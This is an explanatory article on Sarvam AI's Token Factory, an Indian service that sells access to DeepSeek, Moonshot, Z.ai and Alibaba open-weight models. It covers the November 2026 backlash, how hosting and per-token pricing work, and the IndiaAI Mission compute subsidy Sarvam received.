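# Sarvam AI's Chinese models and the Indian government's finding of no misuse

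## The dispute of November 2026 and its background

In November 2026 Sarvam AI, an Indian startup that had received public support to build Indian AI models, began selling businesses access to models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. The service, called Token Factory, runs these models on computers in India alongside one of Sarvam's own. Critics online objected that a company that had grown with government help and talked of technological independence was now selling Chinese technology. Sarvam answered that private money had paid for the chips behind the service. On 25 November S Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), told reporters that the government saw no misuse of its support, according to an ANI news agency report carried by Webindia123, *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over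 Chinese model row* (2026).

### Sarvam and the IndiaAI Mission

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in Bengaluru in 2023. The company builds large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and tools for speech recognition, translation and document reading. Its products cover 22 Indian languages. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, put its total funding as of August at close to $349 million. Nearly all of that came from a single round at a valuation of $1.51 billion, with $234 million from a group led by the Indian IT company HCLTech, followed by $75 million from the chipmaker Nvidia. Saritha Rai of Bloomberg, in Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), dates the $1.5 billion valuation to April and names two more backers, the venture capital firms Lightspeed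 and Khosla Ventures.

Sarvam's revenue is tiny beside these sums. It rose thirtyfold, from Rs 1.5 crore in the 2025 financial year to Rs 45.1 crore, or about $5 million, in 2026 (a crore is ten million). Sarvam has access to some 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and wants 10,000, and it has a $1.5 billion data centre partnership with HCLTech in the state of Odisha. Kumar's explanation for Token Factory starts from this gap: building models requires a lot of capital, and selling the use of models brings some in.

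Part of Sarvam's business comes from the state. Its technology runs voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, the national identity system. SBI Life, an insurer controlled by the state-owned State Bank of India, is introducing Sarvam's conversational assistant, Samvaad, for 80 million customers and 350,000 distributors.

Sarvam's larger connection to the government is through the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme run by MeitY. The government approved it in March 2024 with about Rs 10,372 crore (roughly 104 billion rupees) over five years. Its aims include building domestic AI capacity and reducing India's reliance on foreign technology. India relies heavily on foreign AI. By May 2026 ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in the country and Google's Gemini had 229 million, according to figures from the market data company Sensor Tower that Dhruvaraj cites. For companies that build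 models, the Mission mainly provides cheaper access to computing power. About 20 startups have received it, and Sarvam was among the first.

In February 2026, Sarvam presented two language models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, around the time of the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It later released both for anyone to download, and its *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says the company trained them from scratch, entirely in India, on computers that the Mission provided. Business Today (2026) quoted Kumar as saying at the launch, "Everything that Sarvam has built is from scratch, with no data dependency." A month later the magazine put Sarvam on its cover, and its *The Sarvam Moment* (2026) referred to India's first sovereign model, loosely meaning one that the country can use and control without another country's permission. PIB, the government's press office, had credited Sarvam in a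 February note with reducing reliance on foreign AI systems. The government is still supporting the company's next project, a model about ten times the size of Sarvam 105B.

By the autumn, then, Sarvam was a private company with venture investors and also something of a national emblem.

### Models, weights and tokens

Much of the argument depends on a few technical terms, which are easiest to follow with an example of a customer. Suppose a bank in Pune wants an assistant that answers account holders' questions in Marathi.

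A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a reply by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers. Engineers call the adjustable numbers parameters, and their values after training are the model's weights. Sarvam 105B is named for its 105 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill about 105 gigabytes, so the result of an expensive research effort fits on an ordinary hard disk and can be copied like any other file.

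Training sets the model's weights. The developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, has it predict each next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the right prediction becomes more likely. The weights stay fixed once training ends. Inference is using the finished weights to work out an answer, for example when a customer asks the bank's assistant how to block a lost card. The developer pays for training before the first customer arrives, while inference costs a little each time someone asks a question.

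Both kinds of work run on GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. GPUs are expensive and scarce, so governments subsidise access to them. Sarvam's answer to its critics depends on the distinction between training and inference, because it says it used publicly subsidised GPUs to train its own model and private ones for the inference it sells.

The industry counts text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and also bills by the token. Business Today reported that Sarvam 30B was trained on 16 trillion tokens. Kanchwala, in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, gives a price of Rs 25 per million output tokens for the newest version of Sarvam 105B. At that price, a 400-token reply from the bank's assistant costs one paisa, a hundredth of a rupee, and 100,000 such replies a day cost Rs 1,000. Providers normally charge for reading the question as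 well, but their margins at these prices still depend on enormous volume.

Some developers keep their models' weights private. A customer who wants to use OpenAI's best models, for example, has to send each question to servers that OpenAI or one of its partners controls. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights they publish under a licence. The four Chinese companies in this dispute have all done so, as have Google with its Gemma models and Sarvam with 30B and 105B. People, including those at Sarvam, often call such models "open-source", but in its stricter sense that term also covers the training code and information about the data, which developers often withhold.

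The bank in Pune can download an open-weight model and run it on its own GPUs, or it can pay a hosting service, such as Token Factory, that has already set this up. With Token Factory, the bank picks a model from a list, and its software connects to the service through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to send requests to another.

Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) gives most of that list: Sarvam 105B, two models from DeepSeek, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, two GLM models from Z.ai, and Google's Gemma 4 31B. The technology columnist Satyen K. Bordoloi also found Alibaba's Qwen in the catalogue. Qwen brings the total to eight, which agrees with the count of six Chinese models and one Sarvam model in Bordoloi's *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (2026). Most of the models were Chinese, which helps to explain why few people discussed Token Factory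 as a neutral marketplace with one or two Chinese models.

### From the launch to the government's reply

Sarvam had argued against dependence on foreign AI in the months before the launch. On 30 July it introduced a platform for Indian organisations to build and adapt models. ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) described reducing dependence on overseas models as part of the platform's purpose. At the end of October, Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026) reported Raghavan's call for India to develop its own AI.

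In a keynote at the Bengaluru Tech Summit on Tuesday 17 November, Raghavan repeated the warning that India could become a digital colony if it kept renting foreign models instead of building its own. The same day, Sarvam announced in a blog post that it was opening Token Factory to developers and businesses. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) covers both, but nearly all of the article is about the speech. Token Factory gets two short paragraphs at the end, where the reporter describes the models from other companies only as "global".

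The launch date is better supported as 17 November than as the 16th, the date Bordoloi gives. Business Standard reported the blog post on the evening it appeared, while Bordoloi was writing two days later. Bloomberg wrote on the 19th that Sarvam had unveiled the service "this week", and ANI wrote on the 25th that it had launched earlier in the month, but both descriptions fit either date. The service may have gone live on the 16th, before the announcement.

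Token Factory may not have been new. Sarvam had launched Sarvam Inference, hosted in India, at its developer conference in July, and in August Dhruvaraj wrote about an inference platform that served open-weight models from Indian infrastructure. This could mean only Sarvam's own models, since those are open-weight too. But Sarvam wrote in a blog post, which Bloomberg cited on 19 November, that it was already serving more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone. A service could hardly reach that volume within two or three days of opening. Very probably Sarvam had been running DeepSeek's model for some time, for early customers or inside its own products, and in mid-November it put the Chinese models in a public catalogue under a new name. It is unclear how far Token Factory continues Sarvam Inference.

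The backlash was international news by Thursday 19 November, when Bloomberg described a rash of online comments questioning Sarvam's mission and published an interview in which both founders defended the service. Kumar said the company had not changed its motto and would keep building models for India. Raghavan said private money had paid for all the chips involved. Bordoloi's column appeared the same day, and Business Standard published an explainer on the technology and the dispute on 20 November.

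During the dispute, on 22 November, Kumar announced an upgraded version of Sarvam's own model, Sarvam 105B (Faisal, 2026, *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model*). In Sarvam's benchmark tests, it performed comparably to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, at less than a fifth of the price. Whatever the reason for the timing, the release gave the company evidence to cite when people asked whether it had stopped building Indian models.

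Kumar then answered the critics at length on X, and the news agency PTI covered his reply on 23 November in Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026). His main point, which Raghavan had already made to Bloomberg, was that Token Factory runs on privately procured GPUs. Kumar also wrote that India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them. If so, the 450 billion tokens that Sarvam reported for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would mean that one Chinese model on Sarvam's machines was handling perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the country's consumption. Both figures come from the company and the national one is very rough, but if they are anywhere near right, Token Factory is much more than a sideline.

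On 24 November the corporate adviser Srinath Sridharan and the security researcher Anand Venkatanarayanan published the most developed criticism of the affair, much of it about government policy. The next day Krishnan told reporters that MeitY saw no misuse, a judgement he based partly on what Sarvam had told the ministry. The Hindi daily Amar Ujala ran the story that night in *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). In the headline, the paper said that the government had given Sarvam a "clean chit", the Indian expression for an exoneration, and asked why there was still an uproar.

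### Three charges, and who made them

Press reports don't name most of the people who started the backlash. Bloomberg wrote of comments online and PTI of scrutiny on social media, both without naming the critics. The critics who signed their work are fewer and milder, and one of them, Bordoloi, mostly defends Sarvam. The signed and anonymous objections amount to three charges, which people often conflate although each could be true without the others.

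One charge is that Sarvam misused public money. The government gave the company subsidised computing power so that India would have models of its own, and the company went on to build a business around foreign ones. Bordoloi makes the charge most bluntly, saying that Sarvam has a lot of government money, so the public is in a way subsidising GPUs that mainly host Chinese models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan are more careful in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*. They describe a debate about whether it is proper for a company that had preferential access to GPUs to build such a business afterwards, and they do not allege that subsidised chips are running DeepSeek. They call the questions legitimate and hold that a company which takes public support must stay accountable for the capabilities it was supposed to develop. Bordoloi's charge depends on which chips run the Chinese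 models, while the question of propriety would remain even if every chip in Token Factory proved to be private.

Another charge is that Sarvam broke a promise. This was the main complaint in the online backlash Bloomberg described, which concerned the company's role as a leading advocate of India's AI independence. Bordoloi also reports disappointment among people who had seen Sarvam as India's answer to the big American and Chinese models. The company's own statements strengthen the complaint, from Kumar's "from scratch" in February to Raghavan's warning about a digital colony on the day the catalogue opened. The government's years of arguing that countries other than the United States and China must control their own future in AI also strengthen it. An audit of GPUs could not resolve the complaint, because it concerns what Sarvam led the public to expect.

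The remaining charge, that Chinese models are a security risk, is the least developed of the three. Bordoloi gives it one sentence, which mentions data security concerns about Chinese models without saying what they are. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan write much more about security, but they worry about the companies that host models, wherever the models come from. Firms now routinely send these hosts internal documents, passwords and network details. According to the two writers, underground marketplaces have begun selling collections of prompts and replies taken from inference providers, reportedly for around $1,000 a terabyte, and some of this material exposes the internal addresses of core banking systems. They add that India has no mature security standard for judging whether a provider is trustworthy. The bank in Pune would therefore have separate questions about the Chinese weights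 and the Indian company running them.

Sarvam's two founders and Krishnan defended the company, as did Bordoloi, with reservations. Raghavan answered the security charge by telling Bloomberg that a model on somebody else's servers abroad always carries a risk of data leaks, while Token Factory keeps Indian users' data inside the country. Krishnan treated the commercial service as a track parallel to the state-supported model-building, and said that AI companies need some way of earning revenue. Bordoloi pointed out that American companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI already make a business of running other developers' open-weight models. He argued that Sarvam's investors want a return, that the Chinese models are cheap and capable and their licences allow resale, and that a startup that fails because it insists on ideological purity helps nobody.

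Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, who belong to neither camp, think the public is right to question Sarvam. But they put more of the blame on a policy that gives most of its computing subsidy to a few model builders and neglects the researchers, security firms and smaller companies that an AI industry also needs. In their view, a company in Sarvam's position makes the commercial choices that these conditions allow.

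## Hosting a Chinese open-weight model in India: how Token Factory works

Hosting means running someone else's model on computers that the host owns or rents, and usually charging for the answers. In the argument over Sarvam, people easily confused hosting with using a Chinese company's own app or online service, or with building a new model out of Chinese weights. The bank in Pune could do any of the three, and its choice would determine where its customers' text goes, who can change the model and who earns the money.

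### App, host or raw material

If the bank's software calls DeepSeek's own online service, or a clerk opens DeepSeek's app, each question travels to servers that DeepSeek runs or rents. DeepSeek's terms and Chinese law govern what the company may do with it. DeepSeek can also replace the model with a new version at any time, and it collects any fee.

With Token Factory, the question goes to Sarvam's machines in India. Sarvam holds its own copy of the weights, which DeepSeek can't control. Sarvam decides when to install a newer version, and it could also add filters or retrain the model. The bank pays Sarvam and has to trust Sarvam, rather than DeepSeek, with its text, but whatever DeepSeek trained into the model still comes with the weights.

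A developer can go further than hosting someone else's weights by downloading them and training them on more data, such as years of Marathi banking conversations, to produce a new set of weights. The developer controls and sells the new model, and users' text goes wherever that model runs. Sarvam did this with Sarvam-M, released in May 2025, which was a further-trained version of the French model Mistral Small 3.1 with 23.6 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m*. Sarvam has since retired Sarvam-M, and says it trained Sarvam 105B from scratch. In Token Factory, by contrast, the company sells DeepSeek's models under DeepSeek's name.

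### One request, step by step

Before sending the first question, the bank's developers open an account, load it with prepaid credit and create a key, a secret string that identifies the account. They give their software Sarvam's web address, the key and the name of a model, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If the software already works with OpenAI's models, little else has to change, because Token Factory accepts requests in OpenAI's API format. Sarvam AI's *Models* links to guides for customers switching from foreign services such as OpenRouter, Fireworks AI and Together AI.

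When an account holder writes in Marathi that she has lost her card, the bank's software sends Sarvam her message along with the bank's standing instructions to the assistant and the earlier part of the chat. The software resends the earlier part each time because Sarvam does not store conversations, according to *Sarvam.ai*, from the documentation for LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to many AI providers.

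Business Standard describes three layers of software that handle the request at Sarvam's end. A control plane sends it to suitable machines and adjusts capacity to demand. A cache stores the results of processing recurring text, so the bank's standing instructions, which open every request, need full processing only occasionally. The engine then runs the model on GPUs in two phases. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt, whose tokens a GPU can process together. During decode, it produces the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before. This difference is the main reason providers charge more for output than for input.

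Sarvam sends the reply to the bank and deducts the price from the bank's credit. Suppose the request contained 1,500 tokens, 1,000 of them already cached, and the reply contained 400. At Sarvam's prices for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the new input costs 0.7 paise, the cached input almost nothing and the output 2.2 paise, or about three paise in total. The same exchange costs half as much on Sarvam 105B and about 50 paise on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. At 100,000 exchanges a day, the bank's daily bill would be roughly Rs 1,500 with Sarvam 105B, Rs 2,900 with DeepSeek or Rs 50,000 with Kimi.

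Reasoning output and request limits could push the bank's costs above this budget. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Sarvam bills the reasoning as output. According to LiteLLM, GLM-5.3 stops after 2,048 output tokens unless the customer sets another limit, and it can use all of them on reasoning and return an empty reply. An ordinary pay-as-you-go account may send DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 50 requests a minute, but 100,000 requests a day averages 69 a minute, so the bank would need at least the next plan, at Rs 9,999 a month.

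Sarvam can run DeepSeek's weights without contacting DeepSeek, so DeepSeek does not see the question or the reply, and it does not learn about the bank unless Sarvam tells it. DeepSeek also receives none of the three paise unless its licence or a private agreement provides for a payment. It benefits indirectly, because more developers in India get used to its models and some may later buy from DeepSeek itself.

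### What Sarvam sells, and for how much

The table lists the text models in Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits*, with prices in rupees per million tokens before tax. Some are available to anyone with an account. Sarvam enables others for individual organisations, under an option called Provisioned Throughput.

| Developer | Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Access |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
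| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 14 | 0.25 | 55 | Any account |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash Interactive | 25 | 0.50 | 105 | Any account |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 115 | 4 | 350 | By organisation |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 200 | 20 | 950 | By organisation |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 126 | 20 | 390 | Any account |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 Flash | 13.50 | 2.50 | 45 | Any account |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 27B | 18 | 5 | 230 | By organisation |
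| Google | Gemma 4 31B | 35 | 10 | 90 | Any account |
| Sarvam | Sarvam 105B | 10 | 0.25 | 25 | Any account |
| Sarvam | Sarvam 105B Conversations | 10 | 0.25 | 25 | Any account |

The catalogue also contains three tools that return numbers instead of text. Sarvam Prism and Clef output probabilities for use in decisions, and Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 turns text into a form that software can search. Sarvam's pages are inconsistent about who can use Qwen. The price list puts it under Provisioned Throughput, but one table in the model catalogue lists it as available to everyone.

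The Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai accept about a million tokens at once, enough for several long books, while Sarvam 105B accepts 128,000. Most of the Chinese models also read images, and Kimi K3.1 Pro takes video, but Sarvam 105B handles only text. Sarvam's model appeals to the bank in Pune because Sarvam AI lists Marathi among the model's 11 languages. The company publishes no such list for Qwen and advises customers to test their own languages.

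Sarvam has also changed which model is cheapest. In an earlier version of the price list, it charged Rs 15 for input and Rs 60 for output on Sarvam 105B, slightly more than for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so customers who wanted the lowest bill had a reason to choose the Chinese model. Sarvam then cut the output price of Sarvam 105B by more than half. The new rates are introductory and run to the end of 2026, as does the current rate for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the order could change again in January 2027.

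### Where the text ends up

The founders emphasize that local hosting keeps Indian data in India. According to Business Standard, Raghavan told Bloomberg that without it, Indians would pay for their tokens and then "double-pay with their own data". Sarvam's legal terms are looser than these statements suggest.

In *Every API you need*, a product page older than Token Factory, Sarvam AI promises that it deletes inputs after processing unless the customer asks otherwise, never trains on them and processes everything within India. In *Sarvam Trust Center*, the company repeats its commitment to keep Indian data in India and offers retention periods that the customer can set.

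Sarvam AI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated on 29 July, is quite different. By default, the company keeps prompts and replies for 30 days after the user last opened them, and it trains its models on them unless the user opts out. It may also transfer personal data abroad, including to American cloud companies and to "certain model providers" in the European Union. It keeps technical logs, which include the user's internet address and the calls made, for a year or longer.

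A large customer can avoid most of this. The policy does not apply to content that Sarvam processes for its business offerings, such as enterprise accounts, where the customer's contract governs instead. Under Sarvam AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), a signed agreement takes precedence over the general terms. The bank should therefore insist that its contract require immediate deletion and storage in India. A lone developer who signs up online has less protection, because the policy explicitly covers text that users send through Sarvam's APIs. Sarvam may well apply the stricter promises to everyone on Token Factory, but a developer without a contract would have trouble holding it to them.

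### The licences

Sarvam can sell these models because their developers published the weights under licences that allow it. Conditions vary by licence, but two common licences have few. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for R1 in January 2025 and Z.ai used for GLM-4.5 later that year, lets anyone use, change and sell copies as long as the copyright notice stays with them. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which adds a patent licence and requires anyone who changes the files to mark the changes. Both licences are free and allow companies to charge customers to use the model.

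Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 with a commercial condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. This would not be a problem for Sarvam, whose revenue for the whole 2026 financial year was about $5 million, and which names the model in its catalogue anyway.

Developers choose a licence for each release, so the terms of V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro may differ from those of these older licences. Bordoloi wrote that the licences of the Chinese models in Token Factory allow resale, which is consistent with the older ones. A developer could set stricter terms for its next model, and Sarvam would then have to negotiate or keep using the version it has.

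Sarvam's customers also have to follow Sarvam's rules, which are stricter than an MIT licence. They need the company's permission to use what they get from the service to train other AI systems, build a competing product or resell access. The terms of service disclaim Sarvam's liability for third-party components, which probably include the Chinese weights, as far as the law allows. Where an open-source licence conflicts with Sarvam's terms, the licence takes priority. A customer who finds the restrictions too tight can download the same weights and run them elsewhere.

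### The market for local tokens

A host that wants to offer the best open-weight models currently has to offer Chinese ones. If Sarvam had offered only American and European models, customers looking for the strongest model they could run in India would have gone elsewhere.

Indian companies wanted Chinese models well before November. They were turning to models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to hold down their AI bills, according to a Nikkei report summarized in ChinaTechNews.com's *Indian Companies Increasingly Turn To Chinese LLMs* (2026). Puneet Kumar, who runs the Indian venture capital arm of the investment group Mirae Asset, said that several consumer technology startups he had met since mid-2025 used such models. Without Token Factory, companies like these may use the same Chinese models on foreign servers.

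Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's co-founder, says that India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them, meaning that questions sent from India are answered on GPUs abroad and the payment goes abroad too. According to Rediff, Sarvam presents Token Factory as a cheaper and faster service that also meets Indian companies' need to keep data in the country. Speed matters most for voice assistants, where a round trip to an American data centre adds a noticeable pause.

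Whether it is cheaper depends on the comparison. At Sarvam's prices, one trillion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would bring in Rs 2.22 crore a day, or about $236,000 at Rs 94 to the dollar, the rate LiteLLM uses. This assumes that 80 per cent of the tokens are input, 20 per cent are output and none are cached. The 800 billion input tokens would bring in Rs 1.12 crore and the 200 billion output tokens Rs 1.1 crore.

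Doubleword's *Models & Pricing* lists a foreign price of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for the same version of the model. The same trillion tokens would cost $240,000 (Rs 2.26 crore) there, which makes Sarvam cheaper by less than two per cent. If three quarters of the input came from the cache, where Sarvam's rate is much lower, its advantage would grow to about five per cent. But a customer willing to wait up to a day for answers would pay $124,000 with Doubleword's batch service. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Sarvam is slightly more expensive than Doubleword.

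Sarvam matches the world price for running a Chinese model, and its main selling point is hosting in India. Customers save a lot only if they would otherwise use a more expensive model, and they could get most of that saving from a foreign host.

Three trillion tokens a day at these prices would cost about Rs 2,400 crore a year, somewhat more than the average annual budget of the IndiaAI Mission. India's actual spending could be quite different, since people use many models at many prices and much of the use is free. Any spending that moved to Token Factory would become revenue for an Indian company, though Sarvam would have to spend some of it on imported Nvidia chips. DeepSeek gets no usage fee from either host, assuming its licence is still free of charge, so buying from Sarvam instead of Doubleword, a foreign host, would not change China's income.

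Sarvam's claim to serve more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is, by itself, weak evidence of how much Token Factory earns. With the uncached mix above, that traffic would be worth about Rs 1 crore a day at list price, or Rs 365 crore a year, eight times the company's revenue in the 2026 financial year. Heavy caching would lower the figure to around Rs 230 crore, still five times that revenue. Either Sarvam's revenue has grown enormously since March, or a good part of the traffic comes from its own products, free use or customers with large discounts.

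### Other Indian hosts

Other Indian companies hosted Chinese models before Sarvam did. At the end of January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was drawing wide attention, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. At about the same time, Bhavish Aggarwal, the founder of the ride-hailing company Ola, announced that his AI company Krutrim was already running them on its cloud service in India. The data centre company Yotta followed in February with myShakti, a chatbot that used a DeepSeek model on Yotta's own machines.

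Krutrim still appears to host Chinese models in India. BharatRouter, a small Indian service that passes requests on to various AI providers, describes Krutrim's cloud as serving Alibaba's Qwen from Indian data centres, along with Google's Gemma and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. BharatRouter offers DeepSeek through OpenRouter, which it classes as a global provider, so those requests may well leave India. Token Factory's range is more unusual than the idea of hosting Chinese models in India, since it offers recent models from four Chinese developers in one catalogue.

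Other companies may also start hosting such models. According to Webindia123, Krishnan told reporters on 25 November that several other startups had approached MeitY with comparable offerings. The report does not name the startups. Krishnan added that the government uses some such services internally, and that it chose open-weight models so that "the data does not leak out of the country". He did not identify those models, so it is unclear whether any of them are Chinese.

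## What public support Sarvam received, and on what terms

Sarvam's award under the IndiaAI Mission consisted almost entirely of rented computing time. The company got six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, at a total rent of Rs 246.71 crore. The state reportedly paid Rs 98.68 crore of this and took a claim on Sarvam's shares in return. Official and press accounts disagree about whether the state also paid the rest. The agreement setting out Sarvam's obligations does not seem to be public.

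### From the call for proposals to the award

MeitY opened the competition on 30 January 2025. Its press release, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), invited startups and researchers to propose "foundational" models, general-purpose models that others can build applications on. The ministry offered grants, credits for computing time and, by mutual agreement, investment in shares. IndiaAI, the unit under MeitY that runs the Mission, had a panel of experts judge the proposals in monthly batches, according to its *Information webinar on call for proposals for India's foundation AI models*.

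The call first drew 67 proposals, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. NeGD (2025), MeitY's e-governance division, counted 506 by 30 April and dates Sarvam's selection to 26 April. The panel worked in monthly batches, so Sarvam probably competed only with the early applicants. Soket AI Labs, Gnani.ai and Gan.ai won support in May.

Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* is the source for the size of the award. Sarvam received its H100s from the data centre company Yotta, in what was then the largest single allocation. A later Outlook Business article, *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*, gives the term as six months.

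A government tender had already set the price. Cloud companies bid an hourly rent for each type of chip, and any company that wanted to supply that type had to match the lowest bid. E2E Networks bid Rs 139 an hour on a six-month reservation for the H100 SXM, the version Sarvam used. MeitY listed the market price as Rs 400.50.

Renting chips at the tender price of Rs 139 an hour accounts for nearly the whole reported bill of Rs 246.71 crore. Six months is about 4,380 hours, so 4,096 chips provide 17.9 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). The bill works out to about Rs 138 per GPU-hour, or Rs 83 after a 40 per cent subsidy. If the six months were exactly 180 days, the rent at Rs 139 would be Rs 245.96 crore, less than Rs 1 crore below the reported total. The bill therefore leaves practically no room for salaries, data or unrestricted cash for Sarvam.

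The tender also saved Sarvam money that no subsidy figure includes. MeitY's market price looks high, since PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026) put global rates at just over Rs 200 an hour. Even at Rs 200, the same computing time would have cost about Rs 359 crore. Because the cloud companies had bid low, Sarvam saved around Rs 110 crore before any subsidy.

The computing time was worth about $26 million at Rs 94 to the dollar, which was a lot of help for a young company. Judging by Dhruvaraj's totals, Sarvam had raised only about $40 million from investors before its big round in 2026. The company had little else to train a large model with when it received the computing time, though its later funding was much larger.

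Yotta owned the chips, so when the rental ended, Sarvam kept the models it had trained but had no subsidised machines left to use for DeepSeek. It is unclear from press accounts exactly when the rental began and ended, or whether the government extended it.

### How much of the bill did the state pay?

The reported subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore is exactly 40 per cent of the bill, in line with the scheme's general rule. When MeitY announced the scheme, it said that the Mission would bear up to 40 per cent of eligible users' costs. The government gave the same percentage in a March 2025 answer to Parliament, published by the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025). If the reported figure is right, Sarvam paid the other Rs 148 crore itself. That would have been a heavy but possible expense, taking about two fifths of the money it had raised before 2026.

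Other reports from 2025 say the state covered the full cost of compute. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* and Outlook Business both cite a story by the news site Moneycontrol, in which an unnamed source said that builders of foundational models got a 100 per cent subsidy and that the 40 per cent rate was for other work. Outlook Business includes Sarvam's 40 per cent figure in the same article and does not explain the contradiction.

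The Mission's budget may explain this. A parliamentary answer, MeitY's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), lists Rs 4,563 crore for computing capacity and a separate Rs 1,971 crore for the Innovation Centre, the part of the Mission that funds models. The computing budget could have paid the standard 40 per cent and the Innovation Centre the remaining 60. This is plausible because Sarvam was an Innovation Centre project, but it is a guess, as no official document seems to describe such a split.

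A government note from 21 February 2026 is consistent with the account that the state covered 100 per cent of the cost. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts Sarvam's "financial and compute support" at Rs 246.72 crore, which matches the full bill to within rounding. Either the state covered the whole bill, or the writer counted the total cost of a subsidised project as support. The writer could easily have confused the two figures, since the Mission's public list of awards, IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, has one column for the subsidy and another for the "bill of materials", the full priced order.

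PIB's *India AI Stack*, published 17 days earlier, puts the help for startups building models at up to 25 per cent of computing costs, through a mix of grants and equity. For Sarvam that would be at most Rs 62 crore, which cannot be the total if Sarvam received Rs 98.68 crore. The 25 per cent may be extra help on top of the standard subsidy, or a rule for later applicants.

Sarvam appears to have received public support worth between Rs 99 crore and Rs 247 crore. The lower figure is better documented, since it matches both the general rule and a specific reported award, but the government's own press office supports the higher one. MeitY could settle the matter by publishing the relevant line of its accounts.

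All these sums may also be commitments rather than payments. In February 2026, *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, put the computing subsidy "disbursed" so far at over Rs 1,100 crore. But its budget figures show that the whole Mission spent Rs 19 crore in the 2025 financial year and expected to spend Rs 800 crore in 2026, so the state can't have paid out Rs 1,100 crore for computing alone by then. The figure most likely covers approved awards, some of them still unpaid.

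### The GPU-hours reported to Parliament

In July 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament that the Mission had supported 237 projects with 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). ANI repeated the number two weeks later in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

Sarvam's award alone comes to 17.9 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the total reported for everyone. There is an error in the award figure, the total or the ministry's counting method.

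The total of 9.3 million GPU hours looks more doubtful than the award. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), another analysis from February, found 15,114 of the Mission's GPUs in use. That many chips would reach the total in 26 days. The subsidy doesn't match the total either. IndiaAI's list of awards showed Rs 1,325.87 crore in subsidies in May 2026, which works out to more than Rs 1,400 per GPU hour, about ten times the full rent of an H100.

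Perhaps the ministry left the model builders out of its count of hours. This would explain why Sarvam's award exceeds the total, but the subsidies to everyone else would still be far too large for the hours counted. The ministry may instead have confused "lakh" with "million", which would fit the figures better. With 93.18 million hours, the subsidy would average Rs 142 an hour, about the rent of one H100, and the 15,114 chips would take about eight and a half months to provide those hours. It would also suggest that the state had been paying most or all of the rent for the large projects, as Moneycontrol's source said. This is all inferred from round numbers, though, and press reports don't mention any correction to the figure given to Parliament.

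### The state's stake in Sarvam

Sarvam gave the government compulsorily convertible debentures in return for the subsidised computing. These are loans that a company must repay in new shares instead of cash. Free Press Journal, citing The Economic Times, wrote that the government expected to convert them during Sarvam's $300 million funding round and own one to two per cent of the company. An official told The Economic Times that the state had to get some kind of "value capture" in return for support under the Mission.

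In mid-2025, Pratyush Kumar was already describing the support as compute in exchange for equity, according to Outlook Business. The call for proposals had also mentioned investment in shares, but as a later stage, after the initial grants or credits.

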